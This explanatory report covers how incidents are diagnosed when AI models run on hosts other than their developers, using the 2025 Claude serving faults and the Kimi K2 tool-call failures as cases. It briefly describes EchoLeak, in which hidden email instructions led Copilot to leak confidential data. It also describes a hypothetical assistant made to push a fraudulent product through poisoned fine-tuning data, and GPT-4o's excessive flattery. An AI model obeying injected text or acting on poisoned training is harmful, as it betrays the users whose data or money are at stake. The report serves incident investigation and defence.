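# Who can diagnose a misbehaving AI model hosted far from its developer

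## Hosts, developers and the evidence each one holds

Organisations often run AI models that they did not train. A bank may rent a chatbot model from a cloud company, a ministry may install one on a network with no link to the internet, and a small firm may download one and run it on its own machines. When such a model begins to give wrong or harmful answers, more than one organisation usually holds the evidence needed to work out what went wrong and where.

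The developer trained the model, the host runs it on its own machines, and the operator (the "deployer" in European law) puts it to use, for instance in a product for its own customers. The operator may also be the host. A single company can fill all three roles, as Google does with its Gemini app, in which case diagnosis happens within the company.

### From a request to an answer

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a network, and training as the automatic adjustment of those strengths when the model makes mistakes. Because engineers don't choose the weights themselves, they can't trace a fault to a line of code, as a programmer might in ordinary software. The survey also distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems,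 such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A complaint about "the AI" may concern any of these parts.

A model's weights need software and hardware, together called the serving stack, to turn a request into an answer. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM, a widely used serving program. The program first splits the text into tokens, the word-pieces that a model reads. A scheduler decides which waiting requests go into the next round, and the model processes many users' requests together. In each round, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The program picks one (partly at random, within limits such as the "temperature" setting), adds it to the text and starts again. It stops at an end marker or a length limit and turns the tokens back into words. The intermediate numbers that the model computes are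 called its activations.

Other software shapes a request before it reaches the model. Many operators add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. A chat template then arranges the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new message in the exact token format the model was trained on. Faulty templates caused some of the problems with Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, when companies other than its developer hosted it.

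An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a payment system. Because the model cannot run anything itself, it produces a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to run a program. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the operator's application runs the program and returns the result to the model, which then continues. Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for the code that manages this loop. Some tools run on the developer's servers instead, and the application receives only a record of what ran and what came back. An agent's mistake at step nine may have come from something misleading it read at step two, so an investigator needs the whole sequence.

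### Four hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer is also the host. Operators send requests over the internet, and the developer's engineers can examine traffic, weights and training records together. But even these engineers may lack logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements to store no data, which may rule out a full investigation later.

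A developer that does not publish a model's weights may still let a cloud company run a copy and sell access. Amazon Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's *Data retention* adds that developers do not receive customers' prompts or answers, though AWS itself keeps them for up to 30 days for a few recent Claude models. AWS advises customers to turn on their own logs. The developer may not see any example of a failure until a customer sends one.

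A stricter version puts the closed weights on an isolated network, as with Claude on classified American networks. Moving logs out or the developer's tools in requires permission. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at workshops of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked how to monitor a model on such a network at all.

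*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and which users can modify without restriction. Anyone hosting such a model has all of it, and the developer may not know that the host exists. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all its users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install one.

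The hosting arrangement determines which evidence the host and the developer each hold, though contracts change the details. "Reference outputs" here means answers from a reference deployment, a copy of the model that runs as the developer recommends. Engineers compare other copies against it.

| Evidence | Developer's own service | Closed weights, cloud platform | Closed weights, isolated network | Open weights, any machine |
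|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests and answers | Developer, within its retention terms; operator, for its own application | Host or operator, if either keeps them | Host and operator, inside the network | Host and operator, if they keep them |
| Weights | Developer | Developer; a copy on the host's machines | Developer; a copy inside the network | Anyone |
| Activations from the failing request | Developer, if it was recording | Nobody, unless the host's stack was recording | Nobody, unless the host's stack was recording | Host, if it was recording |
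| Reference outputs | Developer | Developer | Developer; host, if the developer supplied some | Developer; anyone able to run a reference deployment |
| Training data and records | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer alone |
| Earlier versions | Developer | Developer; host, for versions it still serves | Developer; host, for copies it kept | Anyone, for published versions; developer, for the rest |

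A contract or encryption may prevent a host's staff from opening the copy of a model stored on the host's machines, leaving the host with little more than physical custody of the weights.

The evidence also decays at very different speeds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks it from shortest-lived to longest-lived: activations, which the chip may overwrite within a single request, then the assembled prompt, traffic to and from tools, logs, and finally weights and training data. The result is what the paper calls an inversion, in which the evidence most likely to explain an incident is durable but stays with the developer, out of reach of whoever the incident hits first.

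Lost activations are a smaller problem than their ranking implies for anyone who holds the weights, because running the same tokens through the same weights produces nearly the same activations again. Nobody can regenerate the input, so a host that saved the exact token sequence has kept most of what it needs, unless the fault was in the machine that ran the model.

### Black-box and white-box access

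An investigator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of outside evaluations today. White-box access lets an investigator read or change the model's weights and activations.

"Grey-box" access, which falls between black-box and white-box access, has no settled definition. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each token. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and tool records with no view of the internals. They also count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat it separately, as information about the model. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model without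 its training data therefore has white-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definition, but not full white-box access under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's. The difference matters because examining the weights can reveal that a model has a habit, while the training data may reveal where the habit came from.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an imaginary case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has its logs, establishes that a suspect document in its database does not produce the behaviour on its own. The developer, which has the training data, links the behaviour to poisoned examples used in fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). A regulator with only the outputs can demonstrate the pattern but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or in the text it was given, and by the time the regulator asks,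 the developer has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign high confidence to the developer's finding, medium to the firm's and low to the regulator's. These ratings are their judgement about an invented incident, and they have not yet tried the procedure on a body of real investigations. The regulator's difficulty is real, though, because different faults can produce identical answers.

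### Five steps of diagnosis

Diagnosis has five steps: detect the misbehaviour, reproduce it, locate the faulty layer, explain the cause and repair it. The steps require different evidence, and a party well placed to do one may be unable to do the next.

Detecting misbehaviour requires live traffic and some idea of what normal behaviour looks like. The best figures come from Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), who studied 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform between April and June 2025 in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. Automatic alarms caught 115 of them before any customer complained. However, all 156 incidents carried a web error code, meaning that the service failed to answer, answered too late or rejected the request. Only about five were classed as invalid output. A model that gives a prompt, fluent but wrong answer returns the code for success,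 so an alarm that relies on error codes would miss it. To catch wrong answers, a host needs somebody who knows how the model ought to respond, and operators often don't. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners who build on other people's models and surveyed 86, and found that poor documentation and gaps in knowledge were among the obstacles.

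To reproduce a failure, an investigator needs the exact input and the conditions around it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the model version, the sampling settings, the random seed, the state of any database or tool, and the request's route through the host's machines. An outsider usually cannot prove which version of a model gave a particular answer.

Locating the fault requires a second copy to compare with and control over the parts. Explaining it requires finding the root cause, the earliest fault whose removal would have prevented the misbehaviour. If that cause lies in the weights, the useful evidence is training data, records of what changed between versions and, perhaps, activations. Even complete access may not be enough. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even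 to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes, each beneficial in its own tests, had together caused the problem.

Repairing a fault requires permission to change the faulty part, but not always an explanation of what went wrong. In 75 of Microsoft's 156 incidents, the engineers only watched, a choice that Ranganathan and colleagues associate with faults that pass or resolve on their own. A developer can likewise withdraw a bad version before it knows what is wrong with it, but a host can do so only if it kept an earlier version.

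### Layers, and how to tell them apart

A fault can lie in the input (what the user asked), the application (system prompt, scaffolding, filters and tool permissions), the serving stack, the weights, or the surroundings (the web pages, emails, documents and tools that an agent meets while it works). In two incidents that Ezell and colleagues discuss, the symptom revealed little about where the fault lay. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to the system prompt, although it looked like a fault in the model. In the second incident, which security researchers named EchoLeak, hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The malicious text was in the surroundings, but the application also failed to filter it and the model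 may have obeyed it. The repair had to be made outside the surroundings because nobody can prevent all malicious emails.

The basic way to find which layer is at fault is to change one and hold the rest fixed. Suppose a housing association uses an open-weight model, run on a hosting company's machines, to turn tenants' messages into repair bookings. After a weekend, the bookings start to show wrong flat numbers. The engineers resend 200 messages that went wrong, and the error returns in 120. They send the same messages, with the same system prompt and settings, to a reference deployment, and the error appears in 3. The input, application and weights were identical in both runs, and the task involves no outside tools, so the fault must be in the host's serving stack. On the host's machines, the engineers swap in the developer's chat template and still get 118 errors. They then restore the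 old template and return to the previous week's serving software. The errors fall to 4, which shows that the weekend's software update caused the problem.

If the reference deployment had also failed 120 times, the likely cause would have been something the two runs shared, and the next experiment would have been to try a plainer system prompt or an earlier version of the weights. This reasoning also depends on both deployments using the same weights. Hosts sometimes compress weights to save memory, so comparing checksums of the files first is worthwhile.

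Rare faults make diagnosis even harder. If a fault strikes a share *p* of requests at random, the chance that *n* replays show nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one request in a thousand, 200 replays have an 82 per cent chance of showing nothing, and a developer needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. A developer who replays a customer's complaint a few dozen times and finds nothing therefore has very little evidence against a rare fault.

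A company hosting an open-weight model could run all of these experiments itself. If the model's weights were closed and it ran on a cloud platform, the operator or the host would have the failing messages, the host would have the serving software, and the developer would have the reference deployment. The same afternoon of work would then need up to three organisations, and someone would have to consent to sharing tenants' messages.

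### Triage, monitoring and red-teaming

Responders have to act before the diagnosis is finished, so they first triage the incident by severity, likely source and who must act. Microsoft's severity scale runs from 0, the most critical, to 4. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) divides the work that follows by role. Organisations that deploy AI disable the affected application or cut off a compromised connection, while AI providers isolate the machines that serve the model, return to an earlier version or retrain. When the host is not the developer, the provider's tasks are split between the two companies, because the host can isolate a machine but cannot retrain closed weights. A wrong guess about the source then sends the incident to the wrong company. Delays are common even within one company. In May 2025, a quarter of the serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied took more than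 about 49 hours to bring under control.

Triage can also destroy evidence. Restarting a machine may end the harm, but it will wipe the machine's memory, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to first collect whatever evidence they can reach that would disappear soonest.

Incidents come to light mainly through monitoring and red-teaming. Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation, and contrast it with tests before release, whose controlled settings cannot account for real conditions. In red-teaming, testers write hostile or awkward inputs to try to make the model misbehave, before or after release. Monitoring requires access to traffic, which the host or the operator controls, while red-teaming requires only a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers red-team more effectively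 when they can also see the model's activations.

A monitoring team will miss failures that its alarms can't detect or that no user has yet triggered. A red team can find failures before any user does, but if it tests the developer's copy of the model, it will miss faults that exist only in one host's serving stack.

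## Claude on three platforms in 2025: three faults at once

Between August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, received worse answers than usual, and for several weeks Anthropic could not tell them why. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the serving stack. Anthropic had the weights, the training records and engineers who knew the serving software, so the case suggests that such faults are hard to diagnose even for a company with nearly all the evidence.

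Anthropic sold Claude through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models ran on Nvidia's graphics processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and each kind of chip needs its own optimised version of the serving software. Anthropic aims for equal quality everywhere, but a fault can arise on only one kind of chip or in only one sales channel.

### Misrouted requests, stray characters and a compiler error

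The first fault was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, process up to a million tokens at once, and had configured separate servers for these long requests. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long texts handled short ones worse. In some open-weight models, the adjustment that lets them process very long texts can impair performance on short ones, and something similar may have happened here.

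On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, and many more short requests began going to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong kind of server would probably have the next one sent there too. Some people were therefore affected much more than the average user.

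The other two platforms were much less affected. On Bedrock, where the error began on 12 August, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, about one-ninetieth of the peak share on Anthropic's own service. On Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 per cent.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its own service's TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some programmers received code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

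The compiler error affected how Claude's tokens were chosen on TPUs. Before the serving program picks a token, it discards all but the most probable candidates. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those candidates. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so two steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they deployed a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. However, it had also been hiding a separate bug in XLA, the compiler that turns program code into instructions for Google's chips. Without the workaround, the approximate method sometimes returned completely wrong candidates.

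The compiler error appeared only in certain model configurations and at certain batch sizes, a batch being the group of requests that a chip processes together. The quality of a user's answer could therefore depend on how many other people had sent requests at the same moment. The error also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. As a result, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Saving the exact token sequence of a failed request would have helped a host little here, because resending the tokens does not recreate the batch.

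Anthropic confirmed the compiler error in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never reproduced the error in that model. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the top candidates, which was slightly less efficient, and gave the compiler's engineers a short program that triggered the bug. Anthropic did not write the compiler, but it could restore its own service before anyone had fixed the bug.

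### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation at the end of the month, once the complaints had become frequent and persistent.

Anthropic's usual checks had not caught any of the faults. Before a change reaches everyone, the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers try the model by hand, and a small "canary" group gets the new version first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the finished task may therefore miss mistakes that a user watching every step would see.

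The evaluations were also noisy, which made faults affecting few requests hard to detect. Suppose that 2 per cent of answers are bad on a normal day, and that one misrouted request in five produces an additional bad answer. If 16 per cent of requests are misrouted, a tester who grades about 530 answers from before the fault and 530 from during it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If only 0.8 per cent are misrouted, as in most of August, the tester needs about 125,000 answers from each period for the same chance. These error rates are invented, but the problem would be similar with any plausible rates.

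Even a large evaluation cannot reveal a routing error if its requests go straight to correctly configured servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and has added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

The faults overlapped and affected different models at different rates, so users' reports often contradicted one another, and together the faults looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It disclosed the faults in stages. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) records that the company first reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, and by 9 September had added a month-long fault in Sonnet 4 and a shorter one in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that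 the shorter fault had also affected Opus 3.

### User privacy and debugging

Anthropic's privacy rules also hindered diagnosis by limiting how and when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that this kept engineers from the failing examples they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Users could share such examples by pressing the "thumbs down" button in the Claude apps, which sends Anthropic the whole conversation, or by filing a bug report from Claude Code.

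Such rules make sense because people share medical details, legal problems and their employers' source code with Claude. A rule that lapsed whenever an engineer suspected a bug would protect very little, because engineers suspect bugs all the time. But the rules can also hurt the users they protect. Because of them, users put up with bad answers for longer in August 2025. Voluntary reports are an imperfect substitute. They come only from people who noticed a problem and bothered to complain, so they are poor evidence of how common it is.

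The rules probably delayed the diagnosis of some faults more than others. An engineer can find the routing error from the length of each request and the type of server that received it, without reading any conversations. A program can scan answers for Thai characters in English text without showing the answers to anyone, although somebody first has to know what to scan for. Real examples would have helped most with the compiler error, but that error depended as much on the batch as on the prompt. Better automatic measurements might therefore have saved more time than freer access to conversations, at least for the routing error and the stray characters.

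In April 2026, after a month of complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in the application, and Anthropic could confirm at once that the serving stack was sound. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code requests from the model. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude kept losing track of why it was doing things. On 16 April Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

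Again, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' daily use reproduced the problems at first. Some employees were using a test version of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also obscured the reasoning bug. One was a display change that suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It credited users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples online with making the repairs possible. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

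### Who can see what on Amazon Bedrock

A developer investigating a complaint from a Bedrock customer has much less information to start with, because AWS gives the developer no access to the machines or the traffic. The best record of a failed request is usually the customer's own, if there is one. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a logging feature that saves full requests and answers, but it is off by default and covers only calls through the bedrock-runtime address. Customers who use the alternative address, bedrock-mantle, have to keep records in their own application. A separate AWS service, CloudTrail, logs that a call took place but not the prompt or the answer.

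When a customer does turn on full logging, only the customer controls the logs. According to AWS's *Capability 1. Providing developers and data scientists with secure access*, neither AWS nor the developer can see them. A customer who wants help must choose which records to hand over.

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a newer serving engine that prevents any AWS employee from signing in to its machines or reading prompts and answers. AWS did not install the usual remote-access tools. This is strong protection against a curious or compromised employee, but AWS engineers also cannot log in to inspect a misbehaving machine, as engineers at many other hosts would. Diagnosis then depends on the measurements the designers built in beforehand.

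The main exceptions to this privacy involve abuse. An older AWS help page still states that Bedrock does not store prompts or answers, but under AWS's current rules, that depends on the model. The table combines the early November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* with AWS's retention rules from late November.

| Model or content | What AWS keeps | Who or what examines it | Does the developer receive it? |
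|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models released before Fable 5, such as Opus 4.8 | Nothing, as a rule | Nobody | No |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated abuse detection; AWS staff may review flagged traffic | No |
| OpenAI's models, except four open-weight ones | Traffic flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days | Automated abuse detection | No |
| Images that appear to show child sexual abuse, with any model | AWS may store the flagged input or output | AWS, which may report it to the authorities | No |

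Customers must explicitly accept storage and possible human review before using the Fable models. The Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme exempts some large customers until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will also keep their traffic for up to 30 days, and the plan is to let them hold the encryption keys and provide their own storage.

For a short time, Anthropic was due to receive the data directly. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review them (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). By November, AWS had moved the review inside AWS. The old sharing setting still exists, but AWS now describes it as a "legacy" mode that sends nothing to developers.

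The stored Fable conversations include any in which the model malfunctioned, but in its documentation AWS describes them as a way to catch abuse and does not offer them for investigating bad answers.

### What a Bedrock customer could have established alone

Even a careful Bedrock customer with full logs and a good sense of how Sonnet 4 normally answered would probably not have detected the routing error in August 2025. Under the same invented error rates as before, detecting it at its peak, when 0.18 per cent of requests were misrouted, would have required about 2.4 million graded answers from each period. A company that sent 10,000 requests a day would have had at most about 18 misrouted, and perhaps four visibly worse answers among some 200 ordinary bad ones. Sticky routing might have given a few users a run of bad answers, which is easier to notice than the same number scattered at random.

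Locating the fault would have been harder still. A Bedrock log entry records the time, region, model, caller, text and number of tokens, but not the server, chip type or version of the serving software. The customer could have sorted failures by time or prompt length, but not by which server handled the request, the one property that distinguished misrouted requests from the others. They could have ruled out a recent change in their own application by restoring the earlier version, and then sent AWS the identifiers of the failed requests.

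Comparing Bedrock with a reference deployment might have misled the customer, although the same method later exposed faulty copies of Kimi K2. The obvious reference for Claude was Anthropic's own service, which at the end of August was misrouting far more requests than Bedrock and also had the stray characters and the compiler error. The customer could have found a real difference and wrongly blamed Bedrock for it.

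Customers can diagnose a fault more easily when it affects something they already measure. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM's proxy software, which passes requests on to model services such as Bedrock, broke prompt caching for Claude Code sessions running through Bedrock. Prompt caching lowers the cost of reusing text that the model has already processed. The answers were still correct, but the share of text coming from the cache fell from roughly 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Customers could see the increase on their bills, and because they ran the proxy themselves, they could fix the fault by installing a newer version.

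### Who repaired Bedrock

Anthropic deployed its corrected routing logic on 4 September 2025. Anthropic says the correction had reached all of its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September. It did not say whose engineers installed the correction on Bedrock.

Judging by the available documents, it is most likely that Anthropic wrote the correction and AWS, or AWS's automated systems, installed it. Developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run, and AWS accepts responsibility for responding to security incidents in the Bedrock service, while customers handle their own side. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, which announces a separate way to buy Claude through an AWS account, calls AWS the "data processor" for Bedrock, meaning the company that handles customers' data on their behalf. Neither company has published an account of how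 they divided the work.

It is also unclear how Anthropic obtained the 0.18 per cent figure for a platform whose traffic it could not read. AWS may have supplied totals, which it could have done without revealing any prompts.

Bedrock customers had little information in the meantime. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote on its status page that it saw no ongoing issues. It marked the incident resolved on 17 September, a day before the correction had fully reached Bedrock.

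## Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

A company that hosts Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has far more evidence than an Amazon customer investigating Claude had. Moonshot designed K2 for agents, which depend on tool calls. After the release, users complained that tool calls often failed on other companies' servers. Moonshot responded with a public test, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, that sends the same 4,000 requests to every host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

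In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer new to the project describes running this test on a downloaded copy of K2 in the autumn of 2025. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. A call is valid if the serving software can read it and it fits the tool's schema, which lists the fields and data types the tool accepts. The copy on vLLM attempted 248 calls, and the 218 valid ones came to about 17 per cent of Moonshot's total. It ended 3,705 requests without calling a tool, about a thousand more than Moonshot's service did.

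### A missing ending, an empty field and a strict parser

vLLM normally formats a conversation with the chat template and passes the result to the model. In the most useful experiment, the engineer applied the template separately and sent the formatted text to a different vLLM endpoint, which accepts raw text. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the rest of the serving software were the same in both runs, so vLLM had to be applying the template wrongly.

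A Kimi prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds the marker only if the serving software turns on a particular option. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template function lists by name, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all. vLLM therefore dropped the option without an error message, and the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model then tended to continue the conversation as plain text instead of replying, which would have spoiled ordinary chat as well as tool calls.

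It is hard to say whether vLLM's or Kimi's code was at fault. vLLM's filter was a deliberate precaution, and Kimi's template worked when the engineer ran it outside vLLM. Moonshot's engineers fixed the problem on their side by listing the option by name, and the vLLM engineer proposed that vLLM also let through standard options that arrive by the catch-all.

Restoring the ending exposed a smaller group of failures. Some test conversations included earlier tool calls with an empty text field. vLLM converts such a field into its own standard form, a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template was written for plain text and copied the list into the prompt, including its brackets, so the model received a scrap of program code just before the earlier tool call. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

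The remaining fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that picks tool calls out of the model's text. K2 should label each call with an ID such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation already contained IDs in another style, such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied that style. The parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop. When there was no full stop, it failed and discarded the call, even if it was otherwise correct.

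Fixing the two prompt faults also made these bad IDs much rarer, because the model follows the proper format more reliably when the prompt is well formed. An engineer who had started with the parser could have made it more tolerant without fixing the malformed prompts. The overlapping faults made each one harder to see, as happened with Claude in August 2025.

### What Moonshot's service did out of sight

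The engineer could inspect every step on vLLM's side, but not what happened on Moonshot's. Moonshot's service renames all old tool-call IDs to the format K2 expects before a request reaches the model, which is why IDs never caused trouble there. Some of the badly formatted IDs in the test had come from Moonshot's service, which corrected them when they were sent back. A customer who moved a half-finished conversation from Moonshot to another host would have brought such IDs along, and the new host would have had no reason to suspect them.

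Another hidden step, performed by a component of Moonshot's service called the Enforcer, mattered more. After the repairs, 318 of K2's 1,325 tool calls on vLLM were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the user had not offered in that request, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. The vLLM account describes this as a known hallucination of the model. The Enforcer prevents it with constrained decoding, in which the serving software rules out, at each step, any token that could not lead to a permitted tool call.

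Moonshot's perfect score therefore came from the weights and the Enforcer together. A host who expected the same score from the weights alone might have searched vLLM for a bug that did not exist. The Enforcer also hides a weakness in the model without fixing it, because it can force the model to choose a declared tool but not a sensible one.

| Fault | Could the host find it alone? | What only Moonshot knew | Repair |
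|---|---|---|---|
| Missing end of the prompt | Yes, by applying the template separately | Nothing essential | Moonshot listed the option by name; the engineer proposed a change to vLLM |
| Empty field turned into code | Yes, by reading the finished prompt | Nothing essential | Moonshot changed the template |
| Calls discarded over their IDs | Partly; the parser's failure was visible | Its service renames old IDs | Hosts rename old IDs; the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser |
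| Calls to tools not on offer | Partly; the invalid calls were visible | Its service runs an Enforcer | At the time of the account, Moonshot and vLLM were still adding an Enforcer |

The engineer credited Moonshot's staff with a crucial part in finding the root causes, but much of the diagnosis needed only a public test, open serving software and someone willing to read the prompts. An ordinary customer of a hosting company would have seen only failed tool calls. The hosting company Groq told such customers in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* that it was working on constrained decoding and hoped to have it ready within a couple of months. In the meantime, it had made its parser better at recognising failed calls, so that the customer's program would receive an explicit error and could try again.

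In November 2025, jscaldwell55 (2025) corrected another fault in vLLM with a code change titled *Prevent special token leakage in KimiK2ToolParser streaming mode*. Markers meant for the parser could leak into the part of the answer that shows the model's reasoning. This happened only in streaming mode, where the server sends an answer piece by piece, so a test without streaming could have missed it.

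### How close the repaired copy came

Moonshot checks whether the model on a host calls a tool on the same requests as it does on the official service, and whether its calls are valid. It measures the first with precision and recall. Precision is the share of requests with a tool call on the host that also had one on the official service. Recall is the share of requests with a tool call on the official service that also had one on the host. Neither measure considers which tool the model called.

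Moonshot's baseline run for this comparison made 1,274 tool calls, slightly fewer than the run the engineer first quoted, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The repaired copy called a tool on 1,325 requests. The published percentages imply that the two agreed on 1,086 of them, so:

precision = 1,086 / 1,325 = 81.96%

recall = 1,086 / 1,274 = 85.24%

The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

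F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 83.57%

A host that called tools on 1,325 requests chosen at random would score about 32 per cent. A perfect copy would not reach 100, because the official service's decisions vary between runs. When Moonshot repeated its test, the official service averaged 84 per cent against the baseline and never fell below 82.71. The repaired copy therefore matched the official service on when to use a tool about as closely as repeat runs of that service did. The remaining gap was in validity, where the copy scored 76 per cent and Moonshot scored 100.

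Recall alone would be a poor guide. In Moonshot's test of a later model, K2 Thinking, the official service called a tool on 1,958 of 4,000 requests, while the host Chutes called one on 3,657. Chutes's F1 of 68.10 per cent implies a recall of about 98 per cent but a precision of only 52. An agent on that host would rarely have missed a necessary search but would have made many unnecessary ones.

Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025 for the September version of K2 show that the two measures can fail separately:

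| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Validity | F1 against official service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Baseline |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.70% | At least 80% |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | 83.57% |
| SGLang, another serving program | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
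| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

Groq's tool calls were all valid, but its choices about when to make one often differed from Moonshot's, so constrained decoding would not have solved its main problem. Nebius made about half as many calls as the official service. This resembles a milder form of vLLM's original fault, although Moonshot didn't publish a cause. Together, Volc, Baseten and AtlasCloud showed the opposite pattern to Groq, with acceptable F1 scores but only 72 to 73 per cent of calls valid. Such similar results from separate companies suggest a shared cause, and the lack of an Enforcer is the obvious candidate.

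The test treats Moonshot's decisions as correct, so a host loses points for avoiding an unnecessary search that K2 makes on the official service. Moonshot also competes with the companies it ranks, though it has published half of the test requests and its own answers to them, so others can repeat much of the work. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which packages 2,000 of these requests for a general testing program, shows that they are realistic. They average about 4,300 characters and include long conversations in which search tools are available but the model should not use them.

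### Six checks for a host

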